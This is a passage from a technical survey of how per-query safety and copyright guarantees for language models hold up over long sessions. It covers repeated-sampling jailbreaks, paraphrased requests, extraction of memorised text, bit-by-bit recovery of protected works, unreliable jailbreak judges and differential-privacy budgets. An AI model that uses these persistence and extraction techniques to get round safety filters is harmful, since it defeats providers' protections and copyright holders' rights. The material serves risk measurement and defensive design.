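Using a single threshold for every prompt would be a bigger change. The paper reports acceptance rates but not the thresholds they implied, so its results don't show what effect this would have had. If the ratios on the optimised prompts were all much higher than on ordinary prompts, a fixed k chosen for ordinary use might have rejected every draft, including the copies. If the ratios were similar, the copies would have been accepted as before.

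The experiment provides even less evidence about models that satisfy NAF with one k for all prompts. If such a model had k = 10, it could copy a picture 8.52% of the time only if the safe model copied it at least once in 12,000 draws on the same prompt. A safe model that had never seen the picture would be very unlikely to copy it in response to a few odd words. Either the attack would fail against such a model, or the safe model would be much less safe than NAF's supporters expect.

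Li and colleagues emphasise the rise from 8.52% to 77.36% because their paper is about amplification. Cohen finds the 8.52%, and even the 0.40% for the captions, more significant than that rise. If a safe model would copy the picture with a probability of 2^-100, a rate of 8.52% requires a k_x of at least 96 bits. With a k_x that large, the NAF inequality still holds but allows almost any amount of copying.

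The sessions seem to have succeeded mainly because the filter was already failing on single queries. If the chance per query had been near the tiny values that NAF is meant to provide, 100 queries would almost certainly have failed, since they can multiply a risk by at most 100. Instead, repetition turned a failure rate that a provider might overlook in a small test into a likely success for the attacker.

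Despite his objections, Cohen calls the experiment strong evidence of weaknesses in CP-k. He suspects that the fine-tuned model had been trained on the protected picture so many times that its probability of reproducing it was very high, enough for some copies to pass the comparison with the safe model. That would also limit how far the results apply to other systems, because each of the ten pictures was repeated until it made up 1% of half a small collection, a far larger share than that of a picture that appears once among billions.

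### A copy on the first query

Cohen also proves, in Theorem 3.4, that CP, the method that takes the smaller of two models' probabilities and rescales, can copy a protected work on the first query. The theorem covers prompts that contain only the work's ideas, such as its subject and plot, which copyright doesn't protect. Cohen credits the underlying observation to Thomas Steinke.

The proof uses an unusual training procedure that trains an ordinary model and also makes a lookup table, which lists each training work under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the finished model returns the work listed under it. Otherwise, it answers like the ordinary model.

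CP splits the data in two, and the protected work C ends up in, say, the first half. The attacker sends the description of C's ideas, which matches no other work in the data.

- The first model finds C in its table and returns it with probability 1. Every other answer has probability 0.
- The second model has no entry for this description, so it answers like an ordinary model. The proof assumes that an ordinary model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability. Suppose it gives C a probability of 2^-100.
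- The smaller probability for C is 2^-100, and for every other answer it is 0.
- CP rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1. C is the only answer left, so its probability becomes 1.

The attacker gets the complete work from the first query, so further queries add nothing. In Cohen's example, a model recites a Dr. Seuss book when given a summary of the book's message. Amplification turns a small chance of failure into a large one over many queries, but this failure is already certain on the first query, so even a strict query limit would not prevent it.

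The theorem is consistent with NAF's guarantee. The overlap Z(x) between the two models is 2^-100 on this prompt, so k_x is 100, and the bound on the chance of copying is 2^100 · 2^-100 = 1. Anyone who checked k_x for this prompt would see that the bound gives no protection, but an average over many prompts could hide this.

The construction depends on the first model reciting C with probability exactly 1. Suppose it instead recites C with probability 1 − 2^-50 and otherwise answers like the second model. The smaller of the two models' probabilities for each harmless answer then add up to about 2^-50, while the smaller probability for C is still 2^-100. After rescaling, the chance of copying is only about 2^-50, or one in 10^15, so a tiny amount of variety in the first model's answers is enough to restore the protection. The theorem therefore proves that CP can't guarantee protection for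 every training procedure, but it doesn't show that such a failure is likely under ordinary training.

CP-k behaves differently in the same situation. If the main model also has the lookup table, every draft is a copy of C with a ratio of 2^100. With a fixed k of 10, the filter keeps rejecting drafts and drawing new ones forever, and Cohen notes that the adapted construction sometimes fails to terminate. With a fixed acceptance rate of 5%, the filter would return a copy, because it would have no other drafts to choose from.

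### Tainted models

The lookup table is an example of what Cohen calls tainted training. A training procedure is tainted if some fixed method of using its models lets a user who knows only the ideas of one work in the dataset produce, with probability above 99%, something substantially similar to a work in the dataset. The same method must work for every possible dataset.

The method has to be fixed before anyone chooses the dataset. A user who follows it can't have memorised the work beforehand, because the same method must also succeed with datasets that contain completely different works. If the result is a copy, its protected expression must have come from the model. This answers Cohen's objection to the image experiment, where the attacker already had the picture.

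A procedure that ignores its training data and always returns the same model isn't tainted, as long as some idea can be expressed in two very different ways. For example, two poems on one theme might be so different that nothing resembles both. A user who knows only the theme gets the same results from the model whichever poem is in the dataset. Those results can't resemble the first poem more than half the time and the second more than half the time, so the user fails with at least one of the two datasets.

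Cohen holds that any worthwhile definition of copyright protection must rule out tainted training, and that NAF doesn't. The lookup table shows this for CP, where k_x depends on the prompt, and the biased coins show it for a fixed k. Copying takes one query with the lookup table and a great many with the coins, so a query limit would help only against the coins. Cohen still thinks NAF may give useful protection in many natural settings.

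### Recovering one chosen work

In the biased-coin construction, a user recovers a whole dataset without targeting any specific part of it. *The Access–Similarity Lens* (Saha, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the construction to a single chosen work. It proves that for any fixed k above zero, however small, there are a protected work, a dataset and a training procedure for which the model satisfies NAF, yet a user who queries it many times can recover the work.

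The user starts with a public description that narrows the work down to a class of candidates without identifying it. Each prompt includes this description and the position of one bit. If the training data contains a work from the class, the answer is slightly biased towards the correct bit. Otherwise the answer is a fair coin toss. The user repeats each prompt and takes the majority answer.

For k = 0.1, the correct bit comes up 53.6% of the time. Recovering a 1,000-bit work with at most a 1% chance of error takes about 4,500 queries per bit by their formula, or 4.5 million in total. As in Cohen's theorem, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the length of the work and with 1/k.

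A copyright holder can also use the same queries to determine whether the work was in the training data. The holder already has the work and compares it with the recovered bits. If the model never trained on any work from the class, the bits are random, and the chance that all 1,000 match is 2^-1000. This matters in court, where a copyright holder has to show both that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is similar.

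The theorem applies to a fixed k, so it fills part of the gap that Li and colleagues left. But it relies on gradual leakage rather than amplification, and its model is as artificial as Cohen's.

Saha and colleagues also tested CP-k on trained models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same kinds of pictures. They measured how well attacks could tell whether a work was in the training data and how closely attacks could reconstruct it. A stricter filter hardly reduced the success of either kind of attack, while training with differential privacy reduced both considerably. The researchers also set the threshold by aiming for a chosen acceptance rate, so Cohen's technical objection applies to their results too. Their standard is stricter than NAF because they treat the trained model itself as a possible copy, whereas NAF concerns only the model's outputs.

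### How far the original paper answers its critics

Vyas and colleagues anticipated some of these criticisms in their 2023 paper. They described their experiments as a proof of concept and said that the method can't rule out infringement in every setting. They also warned about prompts for which the two comparison models have no answer in common. The lookup table is nearly such a case, because the only answer the models share is one that the second model almost never gives.

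Vyas and colleagues address gradual leakage by arguing that a few leaked bits may be a serious breach of privacy but are unlikely to infringe copyright, which protects only works with a minimum of original content. The US Copyright Office, for instance, doesn't register names, titles or short phrases on their own. This argument works well for a single reply, but it doesn't cover a user who collects a few bits from each of several million replies and reassembles the whole work.

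## Measuring a rare outcome and estimating the risk over many queries

The optimised prompts in the image experiment produced a copy in about one query out of twelve, so a short test was enough to expose the problem. A failure that happens once in several thousand queries is much easier to miss. Suppose a tester sends one prompt 1,000 times, with a new random draw each time, and gets no forbidden output. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is 0.3%. The test therefore rules out rates above 0.3% at 95% confidence but is compatible with a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 queries have a 95% chance of producing at least one forbidden output.

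### What a clean test rules out

After n tries without a success, the highest rate compatible with the test at 95% confidence is about 3/n. For a session of T queries with the same prompt, this limits the session risk to

1 − 0.05^(T/n).

After a test with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of at least one failure in a session is 95% if the session is as long as the test, 26% if it is a tenth as long and 3% if it is a hundredth as long. To bound the risk of a 1,000-query session at 1% with the same confidence, a tester needs about 298,000 tries without a failure. A proven upper bound doesn't require these tries because it doesn't depend on sampling.

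The 95% is the worst case that the test doesn't rule out, not a forecast. After 1,000 clean tries, someone who initially considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should estimate about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000. Someone with good reasons to expect a tiny rate can estimate a much lower chance, but the reassurance then comes mostly from those reasons, not the test.

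Estimating a rate takes many more tries than detecting that it isn't zero. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 1% at least once, but that reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000. At that probability, 100,000 samples contain about 100 successes, and the count typically varies by about 10 from one test to the next. Ten successes in 10,000 tries are compatible with any rate from 0.05% to 0.18%.

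All these figures are for a single prompt. If the tester sends 1,000 different requests once each, a clean result limits the average success rate to 0.3%. It barely limits the rate for any one request, because a single clean try is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%.

### When requests have different rates

Safety tests often report the share of requests that get a forbidden answer on a single try. Suppose model A always gives a forbidden answer to 3% of requests and never to the others, while model B gives one 1% of the time on every request. A single-try test gives about 3% for A and 1% for B, so B looks safer. After 100 tries per request, A has still given a forbidden answer to only 3% of requests, but B has given one to about 63%.

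The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and the one with the lower success rate on a single try had the higher success rate when given 15 attempts.

Most real collections of requests probably lie somewhere between A and B. Feng and colleagues describe such a mixture with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The density of the rate θ is proportional to

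θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1),

where α and β are positive numbers. The average rate is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many requests have rates near zero.

### How the risk grows under a Beta distribution

Consider an attacker who picks one request at random and keeps repeating it. A request with rate θ survives t tries with probability (1 − θ)^t. Multiplying the density by this factor gives the distribution of rates among the surviving requests. It is again a Beta distribution, with β + t in place of β. The chance that the next try succeeds is the average of this new distribution:

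p_(t+1) = α/(α + β + t).

This chance falls with every failure, although no request has become any safer. The easy requests have simply dropped out.

The share of requests still unbroken after T tries is the product of the factors 1 − p_t. For large t, p_t is close to α/t, and the sum of these terms grows like α · ln T. The unbroken share is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−α · ln T), which equals T^(−α). Feng and colleagues also work out the constant:

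unbroken share ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · T^(−α).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. If every request had the same rate, each additional query would reduce the unbroken share by the same percentage. Under this power law, it takes a doubling of the number of queries to do that. (With α = β = 1, every rate is equally likely and the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a sequence that came up earlier as an example of success without a positive lower bound.)

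If α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, for example, the average rate is 1%, but half of the requests have rates below about 0.46%, and 8% have rates below one in 10,000.

| Tries per request | Session risk if every rate is 1% | Session risk if rates vary around 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 42.6% |
| 459 | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 93.0% |

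When rates vary across requests, it takes about 492,000 tries to reach a 99% risk, over a thousand times as many as when all requests have the same rate. The requests that have not produced the outcome after 1,000 tries have an average rate of only one in 2,100.

The last column applies to an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request. An attacker who would accept an answer to any request can pick a new one at random for each try, which raises the chance of at least one success in 459 tries from 69% to 99%.

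A Beta distribution assigns no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so it implies that every request eventually breaks. If a share π of the requests is unbreakable, the risk levels off at 1 − π. A few hundred tries per request can't distinguish a rate of zero from one in a million, so they can't show whether the risk will level off.

### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

To test whether a small sample can predict the results of a longer session, Feng and colleagues used 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge (the program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful). They made 10,000 attempts on each request for each combination. They then sampled 100 of these attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would get a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts.

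A simple method is to measure each request's success rate and apply the formula for repeated queries to each request separately. This assigns zero risk to any request with no measured successes, even though a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries and a 99.3% chance of at least one in 1,000. The method's estimates were off by 12.04 percentage points on average and never overestimated the risk.

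Feng and colleagues instead choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. They then multiply the measured share of requests still unbroken after 100 tries by (100/1,000)^α to estimate the share unbroken after 1,000. In one combination, α was about 0.16, so about 69% of the requests that survived 100 tries should also survive 1,000. The method predicted that 74.3% of all requests would break, while the simple method predicted 63.4%. In the full data, 75.2% broke.

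The errors in the paper's main results table average 1.66 points over the 12 combinations, although its introduction gives 1.25. The average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 with 200. The largest error in the table was 6 points, where the method predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety assessment than overestimating.

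The Beta distribution also didn't always fit. Nine combinations passed a statistical test of fit, and the paper attributes the other results partly to an excess of requests with rates near 0 or 100%. More importantly, predicting 1,000 tries from 100 is a modest extrapolation. A forecast for a million tries would depend on how many requests have rates around one in a million, and 100 tries per request provide almost no information about that.

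A tester who can make only a limited number of tries also has to choose between testing more requests and trying each one more times. With about 800 tries in total, ten tries on each of 80 requests gave an average error of 3.0 points. Five tries on each of 159 requests and 20 tries on each of 40 requests both gave average errors of about 3.4 or 3.5 points. With ten times as many tries in total, the choice made little difference.

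### Ten thousand answers to every request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested repeated requests without using any attack method. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test collection, to five small open models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The wording of each request and the sampling settings stayed the same. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 1, and answers rated 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

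| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same score in the first column but differ by ten points in the second. With only a few samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples, Llama gave them to more requests. A developer choosing between the two based on a short test could pick the model more vulnerable to a persistent user.

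The rates also seem to vary widely between requests. If every request to Llama-3.1-8B had the same rate, that rate would have to be about 0.013% to leave 26% of the requests unbroken after 10,000 samples. Sampling one answer to each of the 313 requests would then almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but greedy decoding produced about five. The comparison is only approximate because greedy answers aren't random draws.

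### Estimating a probability without waiting for the outcome

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes too much computation for routine use. Angell and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities by importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers far more often, and sample from it instead. Let p(x) be the probability of an answer x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the unsafe version. Each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) and each harmless one as zero, and the estimate is the average over all sampled answers.

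The weights cancel the change of model, because q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = p(x). Suppose the original model can give only one harmful answer, with probability 0.01%, and the unsafe version gives it with probability 20%. In 500 draws from the unsafe version, the answer comes up about 100 times, each with a weight of 0.01%/20% = 0.0005. The estimate is 100 · 0.0005/500 = 0.01%, with a typical error of about a tenth of that. In 500 draws from the original model, the answer would have only a 5% chance of appearing.

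The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original model. Suppose half of the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer comes from answers that the unsafe version almost never gives. Nearly every set of 500 draws would miss those answers, so the estimate would be half the true value, and nothing in the data would show the error. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the unsafe version with the original model, using a tenth of the requests to choose the blend.

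In their tests, 1,000 draws per request gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But they excluded all requests for which ordinary sampling had found nothing harmful, so the comparison doesn't cover the smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor who sees only answers can't use it.

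The estimates depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases each for 309 of the requests. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 28% with the least safe paraphrase. Sending the original 10,000 times would carry a risk of about 0.13%, compared with at least 28% for sending each paraphrase once. Measurements of memorized training data have a similar weakness. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) found twice as much extraction risk with several attacks combined as with one.

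The paraphrases can also be used to forecast the risk from new requests. If a share s of the tested requests exceeds some danger threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s = 0.5% and n = 200, the chance is 63%. Forecasts based on 30% of the paraphrases matched the other 70% well. However, the random split probably put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, which makes forecasting easier. The formula also relies on new requests resembling the tested ones, but an attacker would look for requests that differ from them.

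### Counting near copies

A test can also underestimate the risk by recognising too few outputs as forbidden. For instance, the 16.2% that Hayes and colleagues measured for a passage from Pythia 12B counted only word-for-word copies. In a study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues also count continuations that differ from a 50-token passage by up to five token insertions, deletions or replacements. Two replacements alone allow more than a trillion versions, so it is impossible to add up the probabilities of all the versions one by one.

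They use a form of beam search that keeps the 20 most likely partial texts at each step and extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens. At the end, it has up to 800 complete passages with their exact probabilities. The near copies among them are a subset of all possible near copies, so the sum of their probabilities is a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability of generating a near copy. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

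The language model Llama 1 13B reproduces one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with probability 14.3%, and produces either the exact text or a near copy with probability at least 71.6%. A 99% chance of getting the exact text at least once requires 30 queries, while the same chance of getting either the exact text or a near copy requires at most four.

Some passages look completely safe in a test for exact copies. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from the book reached the paper's 0.1% threshold only when near copies counted. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero, because the sampling rule allowed only 40 candidates for each token and at least one token in the passage was not among them. The near copies typically differed from the original in details such as the spacing around a dash, which would hardly matter to a copyright holder.

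This method gives the attacker's lower bound b, not the defender's upper bound u. A result of zero may mean only that the search dropped every near copy. One variant also calculates an upper bound, but Cooper and colleagues say it is often loose.

### When the judge is wrong

The chance that a judge wrongly records a success also grows with the number of tries, by the same formula as the chance of a real success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that a judge with independent errors on 1% of harmless answers would record a success for 39.5% of requests in a test with 50 tries per request, even if every answer was harmless.

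When harmful answers are rare, the judge's false successes can outnumber the real ones. Suppose that, on every request, 0.1% of the answers are harmful. The judge recognises 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags 1.09% of all answers. After 100 tries, it reports a success for 66.5% of requests, although only 9.5% have produced a harmful answer. More tries move the reported figure closer to 100% without making it more accurate.

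If each request is tried 10,000 times, keeping false successes to 1% of requests means the judge can wrongly flag at most one harmless answer in a million. By the 3/n rule, confirming this rate would take about three million harmless answers without a single false flag. Having people review the flagged answers is usually easier. This removes false successes but doesn't find harmful answers the judge missed.

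The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore depends on a very accurate judge. An error rate of one in 10,000 would produce a false success for 63% of requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B is somewhat reassuring, because the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests. If its errors were independent, its error rate on Olmo's answers was at most about two in 100,000. But the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's answers, which could confuse it in other ways.

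The choice of judge can matter just as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports the results of sending 50 harmful requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta. The success rate was 100% when judged by refusal phrases and 50% when judged by Qwen3, as mentioned earlier, and 80% when judged by a trained classifier. For one attack method in the same study, the rate was 96.0% by refusal phrases and 2.7% by Qwen3. The researchers reviewed 50 answers that this method elicited from another model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

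Llama 2 7B had a success rate of 0% under all three judging methods when it gave a single answer to each unmodified request. This was weak evidence of safety. If Qwen3's 50% is right and every request has the same success rate, that rate is about 0.7% per answer, and a test with one answer to each of 50 requests would find no successes about 70% of the time.

### One success or ten in a row

Because a judge's verdicts can be unreliable, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak as successful only if the judge gives the verdict "harmful" every time, for example ten times out of ten. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts out of ten instead of a single one lowered the measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge's randomness. The sizes of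 these effects are uncertain because the test set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a rate by ten points.

The rule makes sense for repeated verdicts on the same answer, but not for repeated answers from the model. If a prompt produces a forbidden answer half the time, ten queries have a 99.9% chance of at least one success and a 0.1% chance of ten successes. When an attacker needs only one success, an estimate of the session risk should use the 99.9% figure.

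Even for verdicts, requiring ten out of ten is strict. A judge that flags a particular harmful answer 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time, so the rule would discard 40% of such successes. A simple majority would keep nearly all of them, but it would also count as successes 38% of the harmless answers that the judge flags half the time. Neither rule helps with an answer that the judge misclassifies every time, so Monteuuis and colleagues' stable results at temperature zero aren't necessarily correct.

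### What to report

A single success percentage isn't enough to estimate the risk of a session. Anyone who wants to do so needs the following information:

- **The rate for each request.** A report should give the number of successes and tries for every request, including those with no successes. Readers can then estimate the risk for other session lengths, which they can't do from an average.
- **The number of tries.** This includes the rule for stopping early. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also recommends sending the unmodified request as many times as the attack was allowed to try. Otherwise, an attack may look effective only because it had more attempts.
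- **Whether the draws differ.** The temperature, the random seeds and any caching all matter. If a cache returns one stored answer 1,000 times, the test contains only one real try, and a clean result is compatible with a rate of 95% instead of 0.3%.
- **The judge's errors.** People should check the judge on answers like those in the test, and the report should say how many they checked. A judge that makes no mistakes on 300 harmless answers may still wrongly flag 1% of them, which over 500 tries is enough to produce a false success for 99% of requests.

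## Designing protection that holds for a whole interaction

If a provider measures its session risk and finds it too high, the simplest way to lower it is to tighten the bound on each query. If that makes the model too cautious, the provider can limit what the answers reveal in total, protect the model during training, give repeated prompts the same answer, or restrict how many queries one person can send.

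### Dividing the tolerated risk by the number of queries

If a session has at most T queries and the provider tolerates a session risk of r, a per-query bound of

u = r/T

is enough, because the session risk is at most T · u. With r = 1% and T = 5,000, u must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Unless the provider limits the number of queries, T, the attacker chooses it, and 50,000 queries under the same u raise the bound to 10%. A provider that can't limit the session can instead give each query a smaller share of the risk than the one before. If query t may carry a risk of at most r/(t(t + 1)), the shares are r/2, r/6, r/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds r. With r = 1%, the limit is 0.5% for the first query and about 10⁻⁸ for the 1,000th, so the system becomes very restrictive in a long session. An attacker who opens a new account starts again at 0.5%, unless the provider can link the two accounts.

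The trade-off for a tighter bound depends on the guarantee. VALID, the method that compares each reply with a guide model, has an allowance k per token. For a 50-token reply, lowering k from 5 to 4.75 reduces the bound by a factor of about 5,800, which is enough to cover 5,000 queries. The lower k also makes VALID reject more good answers.

Near access-freeness (NAF) can't reduce the risk below that of the safe model, since the protected model and the safe model are identical at k = 0. If the safe model produces the forbidden output once in 10,000 answers to the attacker's prompt, 5,000 queries have a 39% chance of producing it at least once. That may be acceptable for copyright, but for weapon instructions it doesn't matter that the risk comes from the safe model.

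Dividing ε in this way makes differentially private answers much less accurate. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, consider a person whose data goes into k releases. If the losses simply add up, ε and δ should both be below 1/k for each release. A tiny δ is no problem, but a tiny ε requires a lot of noise. The standard way to publish a count privately is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 1, a hospital's patient count is typically off by one. If the hospital divides the same ε over 10,000 releases, each count is typically off by 10,000, which makes the counts useless for a hospital with 3,000 patients.

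### A budget for everything the answers reveal

Basic composition adds up the privacy losses from each answer. If each of T answers is (ε, δ)-differentially private, all of them together are (Tε, Tδ)-differentially private. This guarantee covers anything a user can compute from the answers, including a secret pieced together from answers that each look harmless.

With ε = 0.01 per query and T = 10,000 queries, basic composition gives a total ε of 100. This allows one item in the data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^100, or about 10^43, which is no protection.

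Dwork and colleagues prove a much better bound, known as advanced composition. It requires accepting a small extra failure probability δ′, the slack. The totals are then

ε_total = ε · √(2T · ln(1/δ′)) + T · ε · (e^ε − 1)

δ_total = T · δ + δ′.

For the same 10,000 answers and a slack of 10⁻⁶, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.01, so the total ε is about 6.3 instead of 100.

The improvement comes from answers partly cancelling out. If each answer is a "yes" or "no" about one person and is correct 50.25% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 0.01, it moves the logarithm of the odds by 0.01 in one direction or the other. The total would reach 100 only if all 10,000 answers pointed the same way. Almost half of them are wrong, so the total moves towards the truth by only 0.5 on average, with a typical fluctuation of 1. The chance that it ends above 5.8 is less than one in a million.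 *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives a tighter version of the formula, which also comes to 5.8 in this example.

Such improvements have a limit. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015) work out exactly how far privacy can degrade over a series of queries and construct a series that degrades it that far.

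A provider can use the total privacy loss to bound the probability of a forbidden result. Suppose a whole session would reveal a certain person's phone number with probability 10⁻⁹, by a lucky guess, if that person's record were not in the data. With the record included, the probability is at most e^6.26 · 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶, or about 1.5 in a million. Most of that comes from the slack term, 10⁻⁶. Basic composition would give a bound far above 1.

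Advanced composition is less useful when ε is large. For 100 answers at ε = 1 and the same slack, it gives a total ε of 224, while basic composition gives 100. The provider can use whichever is smaller. The δ values still add up, so a δ of 10⁻⁶ per answer becomes 1% over 10,000 answers.

A provider can keep a similar running total for NAF with a fixed k. Any particular series of T answers is at most 2^(kT) times as likely as it would be under the safe model, even if the user chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. At k = 0.01, this bound is 2^10, or about a thousand, after 1,000 queries and 2^1000 after 100,000.

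### Filters and odometers

Advanced composition assumes that the number of queries and the ε of each are fixed in advance, but users usually decide these as they go. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an analyst who keeps asking for noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold, so nobody knows beforehand how many queries there will be.

Rogers and colleagues show that the formula for basic composition still holds if the values actually used are put in after the analyst has finished, but the formula for advanced composition does not. The advanced formula relies on the answers being unlikely to reveal far more than average by a fixed stopping point. An analyst who may stop at any time can wait until the answers have revealed more than usual.

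Rogers and colleagues propose two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a total budget and cuts off access before the privacy loss exceeds it. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget. After every query, it gives an upper limit on the loss so far, and with high probability all of these limits are correct. The limits have to be slightly looser because they must hold at every moment, and the researchers prove that some of this extra looseness is unavoidable.

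Whitehouse and colleagues improve the filter so that it matches advanced composition, including the constants. Let S be the sum of the squares of all the ε values so far, including the next query's. For pure differential privacy, where each query's δ is zero, the filter allows the next query as long as

√(2 · ln(1/δ) · S) + S/2 ≤ ε_total.

Here δ is the slack for the whole interaction. With ε_total = 5.76 and δ = 10⁻⁶, S can reach 1. A rough answer with ε = 0.01 adds 0.0001 to S, and a more accurate one with ε = 0.1 adds 0.01. The budget therefore allows 10,000 rough answers, 100 accurate ones, or 5,000 rough and 50 accurate ones. After each answer, the user can choose whether the next one will be rough or accurate.

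A designer who invents a different stopping rule, or privacy filter, has to prove that it works. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) calls a filter "free" if the privacy loss from any interaction with it stays within its budget. The paper describes a general family of filters that update a remaining budget after each query, and shows that this family covers the filters already in use.

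A filter must also count all access to the data. If 1,000 customers each get a budget of 5.76 and pool their answers, S can reach 1,000 and the formula gives a total ε of 666. One shared budget prevents this, but a single heavy user can then use it up for everyone. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) also assumes that a request depends on the data only through earlier answers. If a second service uses the same data but tracks its privacy budget separately, an attacker can combine answers from both services, and neither filter will count the total privacy loss.

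### Private prediction

These budgets can also apply to language models. In private prediction, the provider makes each answer private and leaves the underlying model unchanged. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing artificial data with differential privacy, describes a common method. The system divides private examples among many parallel prompts and predicts the next token from each. It then combines the predictions in a differentially private way to choose one token, adds that token to every prompt and repeats the process.

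Each token uses some of the privacy budget, so T in the composition formula is the number of tokens, not answers. At ε = 0.01 per token, 20 answers of 500 tokens bring the total ε to 6.3. By contrast, as *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, private fine-tuning uses privacy budget only during training.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, measured how this affects long sessions using PMixED, an existing method that moves the private models' predictions towards those of a public model. The longer the planned session, the less each token may reveal, so the private models contribute less. In tests with the small model GPT-2, PMixED kept at most 56% of the benefit of the private data, and only 1% to 3% when the privacy budget had to last for a million tokens.

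Their own method kept 98% at every length up to a million tokens. It trains 128 models on overlapping parts of the data and adds noise only where the models disagree about the next token. Its guarantee assumes that the real dataset is one of the 128 parts, chosen at random, whereas differential privacy covers any two datasets that differ in one item. Under that assumption, someone trying to tell whether a particular record was in the data would be right at most 51.08% of the time after a million tokens, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

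The study also shows that hiding the source of a forbidden output doesn't block it. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made some of the models memorise a test string. Users could learn practically nothing about whether the part of the data in use contained the string, but the system printed it at essentially the same rate either way.

A provider can make a privacy budget last longer by counting privacy loss only for the data that an answer uses. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that look up private documents before answering. Each document has its own filter, which counts a question only if the document is relevant enough for the system to retrieve it. With 100 independent questions, most documents came up only once or twice. The system could answer hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10, whereas counting every question against the whole collection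 might require an ε of 1,000 for useful answers. Even an ε of 10 allows one document to change the probability of an answer by a factor of about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is fairly weak, although the system did withstand a strong test attack.

Once a document has used up its budget, the system stops retrieving it for all users. If the budget is 10 and each use consumes 2, five questions are enough to remove a patient's record from the service. An attacker could do this deliberately, but it could also happen by accident if ordinary users ask about a popular topic.

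*Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) reduces privacy loss further by consulting private documents only when public knowledge isn't enough. This should help with ordinary questions, many of which don't need the private data, but not with an attacker's questions that are chosen to require it.

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) applies differential privacy to systems that generate several answers and use a scoring model to pick the best. Its method adds noise to the scores to protect the people whose preferences trained the scoring model. In the paper's example, any ε above about 0.8 is "free" because choosing good answers already requires that much noise. But that result applies to a single answer. For 100 answers at ε = 0.8, the total ε is 80 under basic composition, or 74 under Whitehouse and colleagues' formula with a slack of 10⁻⁶. A second method by Jain and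 colleagues deducts from the privacy budget according to how long each selection took, so quick selections leave more for later queries.

### Protecting the model during training

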